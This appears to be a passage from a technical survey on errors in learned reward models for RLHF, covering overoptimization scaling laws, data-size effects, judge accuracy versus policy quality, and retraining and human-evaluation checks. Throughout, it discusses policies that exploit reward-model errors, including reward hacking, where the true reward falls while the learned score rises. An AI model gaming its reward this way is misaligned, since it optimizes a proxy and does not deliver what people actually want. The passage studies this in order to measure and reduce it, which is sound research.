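Researchers measure error directly by replacing the human with a large reward model and treating its scores as the truth. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" model was InstructGPT's reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labeled 100,000 comparisons by always choosing the response with the higher gold score, and used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each small model, by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of N responses, and tracked the gold score.

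The gold score first rose and then fell while the learned score kept rising. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with N up to 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

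Random errors alone would not explain the fall. If true rewards and errors were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward would rise half as fast as the learned score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the training data, where the relationship between the learned and gold scores weakens. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

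More comparisons improved the results, but α and β did not vary regularly with the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data were no better than one, but one pass over four times as much data was substantially better, so the small datasets lacked information.

These experiments leave out the gap between labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also make learning easier, because the gold model and the small models share an architecture and the gold preferences can never form a cycle.

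### Reward gain and the 1/√n rate

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for the missing scaling law for data size. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama-based reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons it had labeled. For each trained model, they recorded the largest gain in gold reward that best-of-N could reach on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

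This peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model and noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 80.3 percent for √M. The square root of log M fit clearly better than log M only for the larger models. The pattern persisted when the gold model's labels followed Bradley-Terry, even though 33.6 percent of those labels contradicted its scores, which would have limited the gold model itself to 66.4 percent accuracy against them.

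The paper derives the curve from a simple selection problem. Suppose that the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and they provide no information about the others. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows like the square root of the logarithm of their number. No method can therefore gain more than

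σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 percent, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about a trillion comparisons. A limit of K on the KL divergence separately caps the gain at σ√(2K).

The curve fits well, but this argument doesn't fully explain why. In the selection problem, nothing can be learned about a response that nobody compared, but in the experiment, every test response was new to the reward model, so all the gain came from generalization.

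Under the bound of Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, parameter error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. If the peak gain approached its final value at that rate, 72 percent of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would have come by 6,000 comparisons. On the fitted √(log M) curve, only 41 percent had. This slower improvement does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a linear reward with fixed features and bounds the average error on pairs like those in the data. All layers of these reward models were trained, and best-of-N depends on errors among the highest scores.

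The theorem also assumes that training maximizes the likelihood. Aouad and colleagues made one pass through the data in updates of 600 comparisons, so their smallest dataset allowed one training step and their largest allowed 500. The low end of the curve may partly reflect too little training rather than too little data. Making several passes, as Gao and colleagues did, would help separate the two effects.

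### More comparisons from real people

With human data, the benefit of more comparisons depends heavily on what the test measures. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using users' votes as the preferences. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, the loss fell as a power of the amount of data for every model size. On coding, mathematics and other questions with known answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model failed to generalize. On subjective preferences, the loss quickly levelled off or rose.

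Noise in the test labels could explain a loss that levels off, but not one that rises. Wang and colleagues suspect that StackExchange voters and the test annotators have conflicting preferences. As training continued, the reward model relied less on length and formatting, while some of the annotators still favored longer answers. The learned reward can get closer to the reward that best fits StackExchange votes while moving away from what other people prefer.

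Their data also show how a model can reach good average accuracy before it learns the harder cases. Early in training, the reward model correctly predicted 82 percent of choices when people preferred the longer answer, but only 57 percent when they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the longer-answer choices then barely changed, while accuracy on the shorter-answer choices grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The largest model's training loss dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, which no smooth rate would predict.

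Training on the votes still helped when models were later fine-tuned on other preference data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on smaller preference datasets and used them to pick the best of 64 chatbot responses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark with an AI judge, training on the votes first raised the score from 65.9 to 70.3 when the fine-tuning set had about 7,000 pairs, and from 72.4 to 74.6 when it had 800,000. Earlier training can therefore replace a good deal of new data, an effect that is ignored if n counts only the new comparisons.

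*CDRRM* (2026) found an even earlier plateau. Its judge compares responses using a rubric, a list of criteria written for each case. Performance rose markedly between 1,000 and 3,000 training examples, then stayed flat up to 20,000. An error that shrank like 1/√n would have fallen by 61 percent between 3,000 and 20,000 examples, so sampling error was probably no longer the main limit. The remaining errors may come from the rubrics, the underlying language model or noise in the benchmark.

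The quality of the preference data can matter more than model size. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that its 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best previous 70-billion model on average across seven benchmarks, and attributes the result to careful data curation. The paper compares finished models trained on different data, so we can't estimate a rate of improvement from this result.

Even a clean power law in test loss would be hard to compare with the 1/√n rate for reward error. In the linear theory, the excess log loss is roughly proportional to the squared reward error, so it should fall like 1/n on pairs similar to the training data. Measuring that excess requires subtracting the lowest possible loss, which is unknown, and a small mistake in that number changes the estimated exponent considerably. WorldPM's test pairs also come from different sources than its training pairs, and the 1/n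 rate doesn't cover that case.

### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark can still train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied this with story writing. The reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one. "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first, while "answer-only" judges give the verdict directly. The gold labels came from a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, which agreed with 79 percent of the votes on held-out pairs.

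Thinking judges were more accurate than answer-only judges on human-written stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges were used in training to choose between a policy's own stories, the answer-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges and policies, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a peak rating of 961, compared with 803 for the policy trained with the thinking judge.

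The results also depended on how long training lasted. Training on gold labels raised the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's accuracy from 60.0 to 83.2 percent. The policy trained with the more accurate version reached a higher peak but then declined. After 460 steps, its rating was 501, compared with 542 for the policy trained with the less accurate version. Partly trained thinking judges also sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones.

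The gold judge is also an answer-only model, and Raychev and colleagues trained it with the same method as the answer-only judges, so it may share their errors and overrate the policies trained with them. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also note that the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning itself is harmful. The gap between accuracy and policy quality is less surprising than the ranking, because three earlier papers they cite found that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of policy quality.

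One reason for the gap is that accuracy ignores the size of score differences, which affects how fast a policy learns. Pukdee and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues (2025), among others, suggesting that rewards with high variance are more effective for training language models. For example, suppose a policy chooses between two responses with probabilities π₁ and π₂, and the learned reward is higher by Δ for the better one. Policy gradient training raises the log odds of the better response at a rate proportional to π₁π₂Δ. Training with Δ = 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as long as training with Δ = 1 to reach the same policy, although both reward models order the pair correctly.

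Some training algorithms divide the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation, which removes this difference in speed but also magnifies noise when the responses have nearly equal scores. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, because it covers only the responses that the policy tends to give. Accuracy measured on a fixed set of responses cannot reflect this dependence. For example, a reward model that separates good answers from terrible ones may improve a weak policy quickly but hardly improve a strong policy that never gives terrible answers.

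### Training a fresh policy

In many systems, the reward model and the policy learn together in a repeated cycle. The policy acts, people compare its behavior, and the reward model updates. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a good final policy shows that the reward model is good too, by freezing the learned reward and using it to train a new policy from scratch.

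On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot that Chen and colleagues also used, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on the final reward did worse.

They attribute this to poor coverage. A strong original policy produces mostly good behavior, so few comparisons show the transition from bad behavior to good. The original policy made that transition using earlier versions of the reward model. A new policy starts with bad behavior and has to rely on the final version, which was trained on little data about that transition.

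In a smaller test, an agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. Single reward networks sometimes gave high scores to places in the other room, which the original policy rarely visited, and some new policies earned almost no true reward. Averaging five networks lowered these mistaken scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work in larger systems.

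Later evidence is more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses human preferences to correct a hand-written reward function. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during the correction. Passing a retraining test is therefore evidence for the reward model only up to about as much optimization as the test used.

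### Asking people about the trained policy

Retraining tests need a known true reward to score the new policy. With human preferences, developers can instead ask people to compare the trained policy's responses with those of the reference policy. Suppose the learned reward is 2 higher for the trained policy's response in every pair. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that people will prefer that response 88 percent of the time. If people prefer it in only 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and the true reward difference is about the same for every pair, that difference is about 0.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.28 to 0.53. The learned reward therefore overestimates the policy's improvement by about 1.6.

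This kind of check measures the reward model's error on the behavior the policy produces, where the error may be much larger than on the original data. McKinney and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that a reward model for chatbots predicted human preferences less accurately between responses that it scored highly.

The new comparisons can also train the next reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final true reward. They assume that α and β stay constant across rounds, which they did not test.

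Developers can use fresh comparisons to estimate how much the reward model overestimates the reward of the chosen policy's responses. They can't use them to estimate the other error that limits regret, which is how much the model underestimates the reward of the best policy's responses, because they don't have those responses to show to anyone.
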